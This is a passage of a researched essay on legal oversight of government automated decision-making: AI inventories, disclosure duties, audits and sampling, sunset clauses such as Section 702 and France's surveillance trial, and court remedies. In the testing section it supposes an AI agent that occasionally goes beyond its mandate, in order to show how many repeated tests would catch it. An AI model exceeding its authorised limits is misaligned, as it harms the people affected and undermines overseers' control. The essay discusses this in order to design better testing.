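A 2020 executive order required American agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress later put the requirement into statute. The current rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum requires agencies to publish the list at least once a year, as the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* notes. The Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community are exempt.

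The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the increase over 2024 at 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put it at nearly 70%. They differ because the 105% figure uses an early 2024 count of 1,757, while the 70% figure uses the final count of 2,133. Neither is a good measure of how much the government's use of AI grew. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to fuller reporting of research rather than more use.

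The memorandum's strictest duties apply to "high-impact" uses, where an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its impact. The agency must then monitor the system, keep trained people in charge of it and give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using their high-impact systems.

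About 12% of the listed uses carry the high-impact label. Agencies decided that another 110 looked high-impact but were not, often because the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is the principal basis for a decision and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process. Whether the output is part of the process seems a better test for a register, because an agency that wants to avoid the extra duties can always say that the official who signs made the decision. Several agencies removed the label from some uses around the April deadline.

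Agencies also disclose little about their safeguards. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website that reorganises the agencies' filings, lists an appeal process for only 16 of 445 high-impact systems. It records blank fields as "not stated", so some agencies may offer appeals they haven't declared, but people can hardly use an appeal they have never heard of. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency fell short of even these minimal standards.

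The list largely omits ordinary office software. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets an agency certify common commercial products on a form without describing each use, unless the use is high-impact. If an entry had recorded only that staff had a chatbot, the humanities scholars would not have learned from it that somebody was using one to choose which grants to end.

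The inventory can still give people information to act on. It discloses that a welfare agency in the health department uses AI tools to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with the President's orders on diversity. The agency's grant holders can ask about the tools before they lose any money, which the humanities scholars could not do.

### Australia's disclosure duty

In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees privacy and freedom of information, looked at the websites of 23 federal agencies that statutes allow to automate decisions. It wanted to see whether an ordinary person could find out through simple searches that an agency was doing so. The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reports that four agencies disclosed in the information they must publish that they automated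 decisions. Nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on automated decisions.

An agency may have the power to automate and not use it, so the 19 agencies were not necessarily hiding anything. The reviewers found outside evidence of undisclosed use, such as press reports, for only two. But they did not ask the agencies, so they would have missed any system that nobody had written about.

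The OAIC recommended that each agency publish which decisions it automates and which statute permits it to do so. Identifying the statute would help most with ultra vires, because a lawyer could then check whether the statute covers the use without first having to sue. Section 10 of Australia's Freedom of Information Act also gives agencies a reason to publish. An agency may not disadvantage a person by applying an unpublished rule if the person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing the rule.

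A separate duty under the Privacy Act starts on 10 December 2026. It applies to federal agencies and to most businesses with a turnover above $3 million. The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) lists three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
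2. The decision could reasonably be expected to affect a person's rights or interests significantly, for better or worse.
3. The program uses personal information about that person.

The organisation must then state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information its programs use, what kinds of decisions they make alone, and what kinds they help people make.

The duty is broader than the American high-impact rules. It covers a recommendation to an official if the recommendation is a key factor in the decision, according to the law firm Corrs' *Automated decision-making* (2026). HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that the regulator's final guidance of September 2026 also includes rule-based software and spreadsheets with automated formulas, so a spreadsheet that divides a yearly income by 26 could be covered. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision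 making transparency under the Privacy Act* (2026) adds that the duty applies to every decision made after it starts, even if the organisation collected the data earlier.

Under the federal duty, the organisation does not have to notify people that a program helped decide their case, and they gain no right to request more information or challenge the result. Western Australia's law, in force since July 2026, requires all three in some form for significant decisions by the state bodies it covers. The federal duty is also limited to kinds of data and decisions, and does not cover the rules that connect them. Under such a duty, the department behind Robodebt could have truthfully written that it used tax records to calculate debts, without mentioning averaging.

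The regulator has begun to use stronger powers, announcing its first infringement and compliance notices on 3 December 2026 (OAIC, 2026). The new duty's effect will depend partly on whether the regulator checks privacy policies against what agencies do, which it did not attempt in its 2025 review.

Outsiders can at least check whether the published statements change. The APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* reports that the regulator itself used to state that it did not use AI for any of its functions. On 23 October 2026 it replaced this statement with a list of uses, including summarising material in regulatory cases, and a commitment not to use AI for statutory decisions. Comparing versions is an easy form of routine monitoring, and it suits scope creep well because each new version shows what the agency has added.

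### Inspectors and regulators

An impact assessment comes early enough to prevent harm, but the people who want the system usually write it. The South Wales force had completed one for its cameras, and it allowed watchlists to include almost anyone. Canada reduces this problem with a standard questionnaire, though federal departments still answer the questions themselves. Since 2020 they have had to score an automated system from one to four and publish the result. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision.

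Auditors can check whether such answers are true. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crime will occur. But at nine a year, the auditors would need 48 years to examine the 433 AI systems they counted in 2024.

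They also looked mainly at matters such as management, data, privacy and IT security. An algorithm could do well on all of these and still apply a test that its statute does not contain. The inspector general's audit of the US Postal Inspection Service worked better here because the auditors compared the search terms with the service's legal authority.

Ombudsmen can also ask whether a system has exceeded its legal authority, although Australia's ombudsman did not answer that question when examining Robodebt in 2017. They also tend to report late. The investigation into Australia's cancelled welfare payments reported more than three years after the cancellations became unlawful.

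European data protection authorities have the strongest powers of any monitor in the table. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million, partly for using nationality to score the risk that a claim for childcare benefit was wrong. The tax administration had stopped doing this in 2018, three years before the fine. These authorities enforce data protection law, and an agency can comply with that law while exceeding its statutory powers.

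### Records at each stage

All of these monitors depend on records that someone decided to keep, and the duty to keep records from office chatbots is uncertain. The US National Archives issued guidance in August 2026 on when agencies must preserve material from AI tools. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports that the guidance offers no single rule for all cases. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies in effect shield their decisions from oversight when they create no records of their exchanges with AI. If Justin Fox had typed his question into ChatGPT and kept only a list of names, the judge would have had no rationales to read.

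Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose a framework for choosing what to record. Their approach comes from English judicial review, in which a court can ask what a public body was trying to do, what it considered and who decided. The court can often answer these questions without understanding how a model works. The framework divides an automated decision into four stages and twelve steps. The last column below applies the framework to cases described earlier.

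| Stage | Steps | Records to keep | A fault they could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, buying the system | Legal basis, purpose, assessments, contracts | Lawyers advised against averaging before Robodebt began |
| Model building | Collecting data, preparing it, training, testing | Origin of the data, choice of factors and stand-ins, test results | A model meant to find children in danger predicts repeat reports instead |
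| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Inputs, outputs, versions, times, what the official saw and did, what followed | An official considered the excuse but not whether a penalty was appropriate |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who checked, what they found, what changed, what they released | A department received a warning and kept cancelling payments |

Most research on accountable algorithms had concentrated on the second stage. Cobbe and colleagues argue that the problem often lies in the system's purpose or in how people use it, rather than in the model. The failures in Australia and at the humanities endowment support their argument. The first stage matters most for ultra vires because a missing legal basis shows up there, before the system has decided anything.

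At the decision-making stage, records must capture what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from the manual. For example, timestamps can show whether officials had time to read the recommendations they approved.

Recording everything can make a log so large that investigators cannot find the relevant part, while an incomplete log can lead them to suspect the wrong step. Detailed records about benefit claimants would also be valuable to thieves and tempting to a police force looking for new data. Cobbe and colleagues therefore advise agencies to decide first who will need to examine the system, and then to keep what those people need in a form they can understand. For the imaginary council, a tribunal would need the facts and the version of the rule behind one claim, while an auditor would want to search all claims for the same pattern.

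### Samples and test cases

An auditor with good records still has to choose which decisions to read. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year and a share *p* of them falls outside its mandate. The chance that a randomly chosen decision is within the mandate is 1 − *p*, so the chance that an auditor who reads *n* randomly chosen decisions finds none outside it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a system makes one million decisions a year and 0.5% of them are unlawful, it makes 5,000 unlawful decisions a year. A sample of 600 decisions will contain three unlawful ones on average, but there is about a 5% chance (0.995⁶⁰⁰) that it will contain none. To keep that chance at 5% for rarer faults, the auditor needs a sample of about 3 divided by the fault rate. A fault that affects one decision in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 files, and a sample of 600 would contain no examples of it 55% of the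 time.

This assumes that the auditor recognises every unlawful decision in the sample. If the auditor spots only half, the chance that 600 files reveal nothing rises from 5% to 22%. Reviewers who checked a sample against the Australian compliance system's outdated business rules would have recognised none of the unlawful cancellations, however many files they read.

An auditor who has some idea where the fault lies can do much better. If all 5,000 unlawful decisions are among 20,000 late claims, a quarter of those claims were decided unlawfully, and an auditor who checks 11 of them at random has only about a 4% chance of missing the fault.

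Better still, a tester can invent a case, work out what should happen under the statute, and give the case to the system. For Robodebt, the case of the woman who worked for half the year and then lost her job would have shown the problem, because the software bills her although she owes nothing under the statute. For the compliance system, the tester could have taken the explanatory memorandum's example of the late jobseeker and found no point at which someone considers whether a penalty is appropriate.

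One such test exposes a fault that affects every case of its kind, however many cases the system decides. It also works before launch, when there are no decisions to sample. The expected answer has to be worked out from the statute, preferably by a lawyer who did not help write the specification.

A single test is reliable only if the system treats the same case the same way every time. Robodebt's software did, but a language model may not. If an agent goes beyond its mandate in one out of every 200 attempts at a task, it will pass a single test 99.5% of the time. By the same formula as before, the tester would have to run the case about 600 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. The council could easily do this in a simulation, where nobody loses a payment, and repeat it whenever the act, the gate or the model changes. It would still need random samples of real decisions, because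 a tester can only write cases for faults that somebody has thought of.

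## Do sunset clauses stop powers from growing?

An auditor who finds that a system has grown beyond its mandate still has to persuade somebody to change it or switch it off. Until then the system keeps running, and the law behind it stays in force. Under a sunset clause, the people who want to keep the power have to do the persuading, because the power otherwise expires.

### Reversing the default

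Suppose Congress lets an agency read certain emails. Ten years later, most of the House of Representatives has turned against the power, but the Senate and the President still want it. If the law is permanent, the power continues, because a repeal has to pass both chambers and the President can veto it. With a sunset clause, the power expires unless both chambers pass a renewal, so the House can end it by not passing one. This partly answers Justice Gorsuch's worry in the tariff case about the President's veto, because a law can expire without a bill for the President to veto.

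A sunset clause matters much less where one party controls every vote needed to renew a power, as a British government with a Commons majority usually does. Robert Peel brought back the income tax in 1842 for three years. It still expires every 5 April, and Parliament has always renewed it.

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, pointed out that a significant part of Congress's work already consists of statutes that expire unless Congress votes to renew them. Such statutes give later legislators a say they would not have under a permanent law, after they have seen how the power has worked. Gersen thought them especially suitable for newly recognised risks, where a legislature may have to act before it understands the problem.

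Adler and Walker (2020) want Congress to put end dates on major agency powers. According to The Regulatory Review's *Reinvigorating Congressional Reauthorization*, they worry that agencies rely on old statutes to deal with new problems when gridlock keeps Congress from revisiting them. Permissions to automate decisions become outdated in the same way. Australia's parliament permitted computers to make social security decisions in 2001, and nobody has to ask it whether that permission should still apply when the program is a language model.

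### Reviews, trials and temporary bodies

A review clause requires somebody to examine a law by a certain date, but the law continues whatever the reviewer finds. The 2026 act on automated decisions in Australia's disability scheme has a review clause. If the independent reviewer condemns the automation in 2029 and parliament doesn't act, the programs will go on making discretionary decisions. A sunset clause does force a vote, but it gives legislators no new information to base it on.

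Pilot laws, also called experimental laws, are temporary because they are meant to test a new rule. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás, who has compared them with sunset clauses, explains that the legislature tries the rule on a limited group or area for a limited time, then evaluates the results before deciding whether to extend it to everyone. A law with an ordinary sunset clause can apply to the whole country from the first day and need not test anything.

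A government can also set an end date for a body. This limits how long the body can exceed its powers, but not how much damage it can do in that time. The executive order that set up DOGE in January 2025 gave its temporary organisation until 4 July 2026, but DOGE cancelled the humanities scholars' grants within three months of the order.

### Sunset laws in the American states

In *The End of Liberalism* (1969), the political scientist Theodore Lowi objected to vague statutes that left agencies to bargain with the interests they were supposed to regulate. He proposed a "tenure of statutes" act that would end every agency's enabling statute after five to ten years, forcing Congress to review how the agency had interpreted its mandate and write a better one.

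Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the citizens' group Common Cause. Within five years or so, about 35 other states had followed. By 1990, roughly a third of these states had repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time and ended few agencies, many of them minor licensing boards.

Texas kept its 1977 law, which is the example supporters usually give. Most state agencies there expire every 12 years unless the legislature renews them. A commission made up mainly of legislators, with its own staff, studies each agency beforehand and recommends whether to keep, change or abolish it. By the commission's count, the process has abolished around 40 agencies outright, merged or transferred about 50 more and saved roughly $1 billion.

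The savings are estimates by the body that runs the process, and they are small for a state that now spends more than $100 billion a year. The number of abolished agencies is also weak evidence of whether the surviving ones stayed within their mandates. An agency that expects a review may drop a doubtful programme the year before, which would be a success not counted among the abolitions, or it may just prepare a better presentation.

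Statistical work can in principle separate these effects, because states adopted different laws at different times. Jones and Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, summarise a 2025 study in which sunset laws for agencies were associated with the most consistent economic gains, although the gains varied in size and durability between states. End dates for individual rules helped only where legislators truly examined the rule and it lapsed unless they voted to keep it. They concluded that without a credible threat of expiry, the dates become "symbolic deadlines".

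That is plausible, but the results are only correlations. A state that takes its sunset reviews seriously is probably also better governed in other ways, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the reviews. Economic gains are also only an indirect sign of whether agencies kept to their mandates.

The threat of expiry weakens quickly when legislatures renew programmes out of habit. Suppose a legislature reviews a programme every five years, and each review has a 10% chance of ending it. On average it takes 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 reviews to end the programme, so its expected life is 50 years. It has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving all ten reviews in its first 50 years. If each review had a 50% chance of ending the programme, its expected life would fall to ten years.

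Yearly reviews with the original 10% chance would also bring the figure down to ten years, but only if legislators took each review as seriously as before. A legislature with hundreds of programmes to renew every year would be more likely to approve them in one batch. The calculation also ignores whether the legislature halved or doubled a surviving programme's powers at its last review.

### Section 702 and the deadline of 2026

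Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad through American communications companies, without a court order for each target. A special court approved the procedures for up to a year at a time. The agencies also collected Americans' messages when Americans corresponded with these foreigners, and the FBI could search the collection for a particular American without a warrant. Civil liberties groups and some members of both parties have long wanted to require a warrant for these searches.

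Congress passed the section in 2008 with an end date in 2012, then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal restricted the FBI's searches and set the next deadline only two years away, but it also widened the power by requiring more kinds of companies to help. An amendment that would have required a warrant failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

At the April 2026 deadline, President Trump wanted to renew the section for 18 months without changes. That renewal and a five-year version both failed, and Congress extended the section only to the end of the month, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Twenty Republicans had refused their support, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Congress punts on surveillance powers after failing to authorize a long-term extension* (2026). A three-year version then stalled because it included an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency, a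 form of electronic government money. Congress instead extended the section by only about six weeks (Nextgov, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026).

In June the dispute moved further from surveillance. Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, as acting head of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to back any extension while Pulte was in line for the post. Trump tied his own support to an election bill, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026). The House did not pass another short extension, and the section lapsed on 12 June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this would be the first meaningful lapse in the section's history, since the Senate had missed its midnight deadline only briefly in 2024.

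The surveillance continued after the section lapsed. The special court had approved another year of it in March, and under the 2008 act an existing order stays in force until its own expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still obey existing directives and are still protected from lawsuits. The agencies can therefore lawfully collect messages until 17 March 2027, nine months after the statutory power ended. After that, they will generally have to show a judge probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent.

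Shortly before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to the Secretary of State about the gap. They wanted the intelligence agencies to look for other ways to watch the same targets and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising the surveillance. Under the DOGE ruling, an executive order cannot give the government a power it lacks. But presidents claim their own constitutional powers over foreign intelligence, so a court would find such an order harder to judge than DOGE's.

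By late November Congress had still not renewed the section. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, wanted to renew it before the new Congress arrived in January, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to renew it through the annual defence bill. That would undo much of the sunset clause's value, because a legislator who objected to the surveillance would have to vote against the military budget as well. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

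The sunset clause took 18 years to end this power, and a quarrel over an appointment contributed as much to that as any doubt about surveillance. But under a permanent law, opponents would have needed a majority in both chambers and the President's signature to end it.

The Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire in 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the two it left temporary was Section 215, under which the National Security Agency collected the phone records of most Americans. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the section had never authorised collection on that scale. Because Section 215 was due to expire within weeks, Congress could not leave the matter to further appeals, and it ended the bulk collection in June. The section lapsed in 2020, and Congress has not restored it. In this case, the deadline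 was most useful when legislators also had a specific finding that the agency had exceeded its powers.

### France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance

France put an end date on the use of an AI system. In May 2023 its law on the Paris Olympics allowed the police and transport operators to run software on images from cameras and drones. The software looks for events that a decree lists in advance, such as an abandoned bag or a surge in a crowd, and alerts a person. Parliament authorised this as an experiment until 31 March 2025.

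The Conseil constitutionnel, which can review French laws before they take effect, upheld the trial. It relied on several limits:

- The software could only help to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, and a risk to property alone was not enough.
- It could not use facial recognition or other biometric data.
- The prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use with reasons, for no more than a month at a time.

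The law said that the prefect "may" withdraw an authorisation once the reasons for it no longer applied. The judges read this as a duty to withdraw it immediately. So within the trial's longer sunset period, each authorisation also had a shorter limit tied to the particular event.

Members of parliament had complained that the trial would run for six months after the Games. The judges answered that the trial was never only for the Games, and that the law set a precise maximum length. Before making the system permanent, parliament would have to take account of an evaluation and weigh the system's effectiveness against its intrusion on privacy. The judges could then review its constitutionality again.

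The evaluation committee's lukewarm report became public in January 2025. A member quoted it in the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 2 février 2026* (2026) as finding that performance varied by use and that results for crowd movements were still uncertain. K/Bidi and Faucillon (2026), who opposed the system, wrote in *Amendement n°CL513* that detection of abandoned luggage in stations wrongly flagged street furniture and homeless people.

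A French Sénat report concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either keeping or abandoning the system, and leaned towards extending the trial. A report in the Assemblée nationale reached much the same conclusion. There was a case for an extension, since the Olympics law had left little time to set up the trial. But the software's weak results therefore helped to prolong a trial that clear failure might have ended.

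Without waiting for a proper debate, the government had the extension to 2027 added to a bill on transport security. The Conseil constitutionnel struck the amendment down in April 2025. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital rights group, noted that the ground was procedural, because the amendment had no link to the original bill. The trial had already expired and remained unauthorised until March 2026, when the act for the 2030 Winter Olympics revived it until the end of 2027.

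Three months later, parliament was debating the next extension in a public order bill known as RIPOST. Molac (2026) objected in *Amendement n°CL268* that the trial had only just been renewed. The Assembly's law committee voted to delete the article, but the government put forward a new version and parliament passed it. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the act on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

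A trial originally meant to last less than two years can now run until the end of 2030, more than seven and a half years after it began. Its scope has also grown. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that the software may now watch buildings and other places open to the public that are particularly exposed to attack, and the areas around them, even when no event is taking place. An authorisation can last three months instead of one, and the prefect can renew it for as long as the threat persists, which could be indefinitely for a railway station in a big city.

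The idea has also spread to other purposes. The Assemblée nationale voted for a similar trial in shops, solely to prevent theft, although a joint committee of the two chambers dropped a version of it from the RIPOST bill. In 2023 the constitutional judges had accepted the original trial partly because it excluded risks to property.

La Quadrature du Net calls this a strategy of small steps that prevents any real public debate. The power did grow in small steps, but there was debate. Parliament voted three times, a committee published an evaluation, and the software had no legal basis for almost a year. The sunset clause could not stop parliament from enlarging the power, and each renewal bill gave the interior ministry a convenient place to ask for more. A sunset clause mainly prevents the unnoticed growth that Koops described. Growth by open vote is lawful, and only constitutional limits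 or the voters can stop it.

### Bargaining, certainty and dependence

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, argued that legislatures should generally prefer permanent laws because end dates harm lawmaking and do not bring the benefits their supporters promise, such as better information. In April 2026, as part of the bargaining over the extension of Section 702, two senators asked for the special court's latest opinion on the section to be released within 15 days. Ten days after the section lapsed, the opinion still did not appear to be public.

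Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, replied that Kysar's argument is compelling for tax law but does not apply to law in general. The difference seems real because companies that benefit from a temporary tax break will lobby hard each time it expires, while the taxpayers who pay for it hardly notice. Surveillance or an automated benefits system also burdens people who are scattered and poorly organised, but an expiry date helps them because the power ends if no one acts.

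A deadline still gives leverage to anyone who can block a renewal. In 2017, when Texas's medical board was about to expire, the state's lieutenant governor held up the routine bill to renew it. He wanted to force a special session on which public toilets transgender people could use. The threat worked because both sides wanted Texas to keep licensing doctors. Renewing a government AI system would also lead to bargaining, especially by the supplier, whose contract may depend on the renewal. Voting on each renewal separately helps, as does setting a date that does not fall just before an election or a recess.

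Uncertainty can harm people who have to comply with a law that may expire. Nextgov reported doubts about whether companies would have to keep handing over data if Section 702 lapsed. The 2008 act had already settled this by keeping existing directives in force, but this also let collection continue for nine more months. Ranchordás argues that a well-designed end date need not damage legal certainty. An end date also at least gives people more warning than a sudden repeal. The uncertainty in 2026 came more from two extensions that lasted days or weeks than from the end date itself.

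Dependence on a power is the harder problem, because a legislator who dislikes the power may still reasonably fear ending it. Michigan Public reported that, by the time Section 702 expired, the government said more than 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing relied on it. Supporters can create this dependence just by using a power heavily, even if they don't plan to make it permanent.

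Temporary laws can also still have effects after they do expire. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, saw this as an opportunity. For example, a temporary smoking ban can let people find out whether they like smoke-free bars, and the new habit may outlast the ban. *After the sunset* similarly finds that a temporary law can keep influencing behaviour that never depended on enforcement. The lasting effects of an AI system are less benign, since its risk scores may still be in people's files and staff may have forgotten how they decided cases before it arrived.

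### A sunset for an AI system

Under the imaginary housing act, the agent's legal authority and its login both expire on 31 March 2028. The login's expiry would be a weak limit on its own, because an administrator can renew a login in a minute without asking anyone.

The act also needs a rule for approvals and claims that are outstanding when the power expires, or the power may last long past that date. An approval that the agent gave on 30 March should stay valid, because the tenant may already have promised the money to the landlord. A claim that is still open on 1 April should go to an official. The legislature should not let the council give the agent another year's authority in the last week of March. A renewal of roughly this kind will allow Section 702 surveillance to continue after Section 702 expires.

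Legislators then need evidence before they vote. An evaluator independent of the project and the supplier should assess the agent against criteria the legislature chose at the start, such as the share of approvals that break the act and how long tenants wait. The French trial suggests adding a rule for inconclusive results. One extension on the same terms is reasonable if the trial was too short or too small to learn from, but results too thin to show whether to keep a system do not justify expanding it to new places.

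Legislators are free to vote against renewal only if the council can manage without the agent. Suppose the agent handles 300 claims a week and an official can handle 30. The council would need ten officials to replace the agent. If it has kept only four, the backlog will grow by 180 claims a week once the agent stops, and after ten weeks 1,800 tenants will be waiting for help with their rent. No responsible legislator would vote for that, so by cutting its own staff the council would in effect have made the agent permanent.

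Keeping ten idle officials would lose most of the savings. It would be cheaper to keep a few who decide a random share of claims, and to have trained staff in other departments who can move across. The officials' decisions would also give the evaluator a comparison for the agent's. The council should test this arrangement before the vote by switching the agent off for a week. It should also keep the records in a format people can use without the supplier's software.

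| Date | Step in the housing example |
|---|---|
| April 2027 | Officials begin deciding a random share of claims without the agent |
| October 2027 | An independent evaluator publishes the results |
| November 2027 | The council switches the agent off for a week and handles every claim by hand |
| January 2028 | The legislature votes on renewal in a separate bill |
| 31 March 2028 | Without a renewal, the authority and the login both end |
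| 1 April 2028 | Officials take over the open claims |

An expiry date alone does not control changes made between votes. By the next deadline, the council may have run five different language models under an authorisation based on tests of the first. The authorisation should therefore cover only the system that the evaluator tested, and should end early if the model or its purpose changes without a new decision.

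The legislature cannot vote on every new version and does not need to. If a new model does the same task, someone outside the project could repeat the tests and approve the change, and the original end date would still apply. If the council wanted the agent to start looking for fraud, it would have to go back to the legislature, because that would be a new power rather than a better way of using the old one. Security fixes need an exception, or the council might leave a known vulnerability open for weeks while it waited for approval.

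## What can courts do after a system has exceeded its powers?

A sunset clause can end the housing agent's authority on a future date, but it does not help people the agent has already treated unlawfully. Unless the council corrects its mistakes, those people have to go to court.

Suppose the imaginary council ignored clause 6 of its act and let the agent refuse claims. The agent refused Carla's claim because she applied on day 45, and no official considered her stay in hospital. If she sues and wins, the court can choose from several orders.

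| Order | What it would do for Carla | Could it stop the agent refusing other people? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim injunction | Protect her until the full hearing | Yes, within days or weeks, if it covers more than her claim |
| Declaration | Establish that the refusal was unlawful | Only if the council then changes the system itself |
| Quashing order, or vacatur | Remove the refusal's legal effect | Only if the court also quashes the decision to let the agent refuse claims |
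| Final injunction, or prohibiting order | Forbid the council to use the agent against her | Yes, if it covers more than her claim, but usually after months of litigation |
| Order to decide again | Make an official consider her excuse | No |
| Repayment | Return money the council took without authority | No |
| Damages | Pay for harm, if she can prove a recognised legal wrong | No |

### Orders that stop a system

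An interim injunction is the only one of these orders meant to take effect before the court decides the case. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled people received, and many lost hours they relied on. Early in 2017 a state judge temporarily barred the state from using the algorithm to cut the hours of the people who had sued, because officials had not properly announced the new rule. The judge did not block the algorithm for everyone until May 2018.

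A declaration doesn't force anyone to act, but governments usually comply with it. Even a ruling that leaves the remedy to the government can work fairly quickly. The *Johnson* case, which Sales counts among the first judicial reviews of automated government, concerned universal credit, a British benefit that software calculates from each month's wages. If payday fell on a weekend and the employer paid early, the software could count two salaries in one month and none in the next, and some claimants lost money as a result. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the minister had acted irrationally by leaving this problem unsolved. The department designed its own solution, and new regulations took effect that November.

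An English court may also find a decision unlawful but grant no remedy. Since 2015 it has generally had to refuse one if the outcome for the claimant would very probably have been much the same without the error. The council could therefore argue that an official would have rejected Carla's excuse anyway. This rule suits minor procedural errors, but it fits badly where a statute requires a person to decide and a program decided instead. The court would then have to guess what the official would have done, which comes close to making the decision itself.

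### Void and voidable decisions

Lawyers traditionally call an ultra vires decision void, meaning that it never had legal effect, rather than voidable, meaning that it is valid until a court sets it aside. The difference matters most when the same fault has affected decisions about thousands of people. If those decisions are void, one successful claim shows that all of them are invalid, including those that nobody wants to undo.

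The council approved Dev's claim on a particular reading of "previous calendar month". If a court rejects that reading, and every approval based on it is void, the council could in theory demand the money back from thousands of tenants, many of whom will have passed it straight to their landlords.

English courts tend to call an unlawful decision "void". In *Ridge v Baldwin* (1964), the House of Lords treated the dismissal of a chief constable without a hearing as having no effect. But Lord Radcliffe had pointed out in 1956 that an unlawful order "bears no brand of invalidity upon its forehead". People will go on obeying it until a court rules, and if nobody challenges it before the deadline, it will have the same practical effect as a lawful one.

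Christopher Forsyth tried to reconcile the two positions. He argued that a void decision still exists as a fact, and other people act on it. Whether their acts are valid depends on the law that gives them their own powers. Suppose software raises a void debt and an officer takes the money from a tax refund. If the statute that empowers the officer requires a debt that is actually owed, taking the money was unlawful too. If it requires only a notice of debt, the officer may have acted lawfully.

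Treating a decision as void may also let the public body correct its mistake without a court order. In *Bhardwaj* (2002), a tribunal had overlooked the applicant's request for a new hearing date. Australia's High Court let the tribunal decide the case again because its first decision was legally no decision. This is useful to a department with hundreds of unlawful cancellations to review.

### Delaying or limiting a quashing order

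In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by freezing the assets of terrorism suspects under an order that Parliament had not authorised. The Treasury asked the judges to suspend the quashing of the order so that banks would not release the money. The judges refused by six to one, because the order had no legal effect that a suspension could preserve. Within a week, Parliament passed an emergency act that treated the order as valid.

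The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 gives judges in England and Wales the power that the court thought it should not use. A suspended quashing order takes effect on a later date. A prospective quashing order removes or limits the quashing's effect on the past. The judge can attach conditions to either, and must consider the nature of the error, the harm to good administration, and the interests of people who would gain from the quashing or who relied on the decision. The government had wanted judges to use these orders unless there was good reason not to, but the House of Lords removed that presumption from the bill.

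As long as either order protects an act, the law treats the act as though it had always been valid. In Robodebt, a prospective order could have stopped new bills but made the old ones lawful, so people who had already paid would have lost their right to a refund. The same order would help Dev and the other tenants by letting them keep money they received in good faith. A fair rule for automated systems would limit a ruling's effect on past decisions where the error helped people, but almost never where it deprived them of money or a benefit.

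Suspending a quashing order also risks leaving an unlawful rule in force. In May 2024 the High Court held that the Home Secretary had exceeded a power by redefining "serious disruption", a test in protest law, to cover anything "more than minor". It suspended the quashing order during the government's appeal, so police could keep using the unlawful threshold until the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in May 2025.

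Software makes decisions much faster than police officers arrest protesters. If the council's agent handles 300 claims a week, a three-month suspension would let it process about 3,900 more. Sales wants courts to design orders that give a public body time to correct the error without scrapping an expensive and generally effective AI system. That goal is reasonable, but it rarely requires suspending the whole order. A programmer can remove the agent's "refuse" function in an afternoon, so a court could immediately quash the council's authority for automated refusals and let the agent continue to approve claims.

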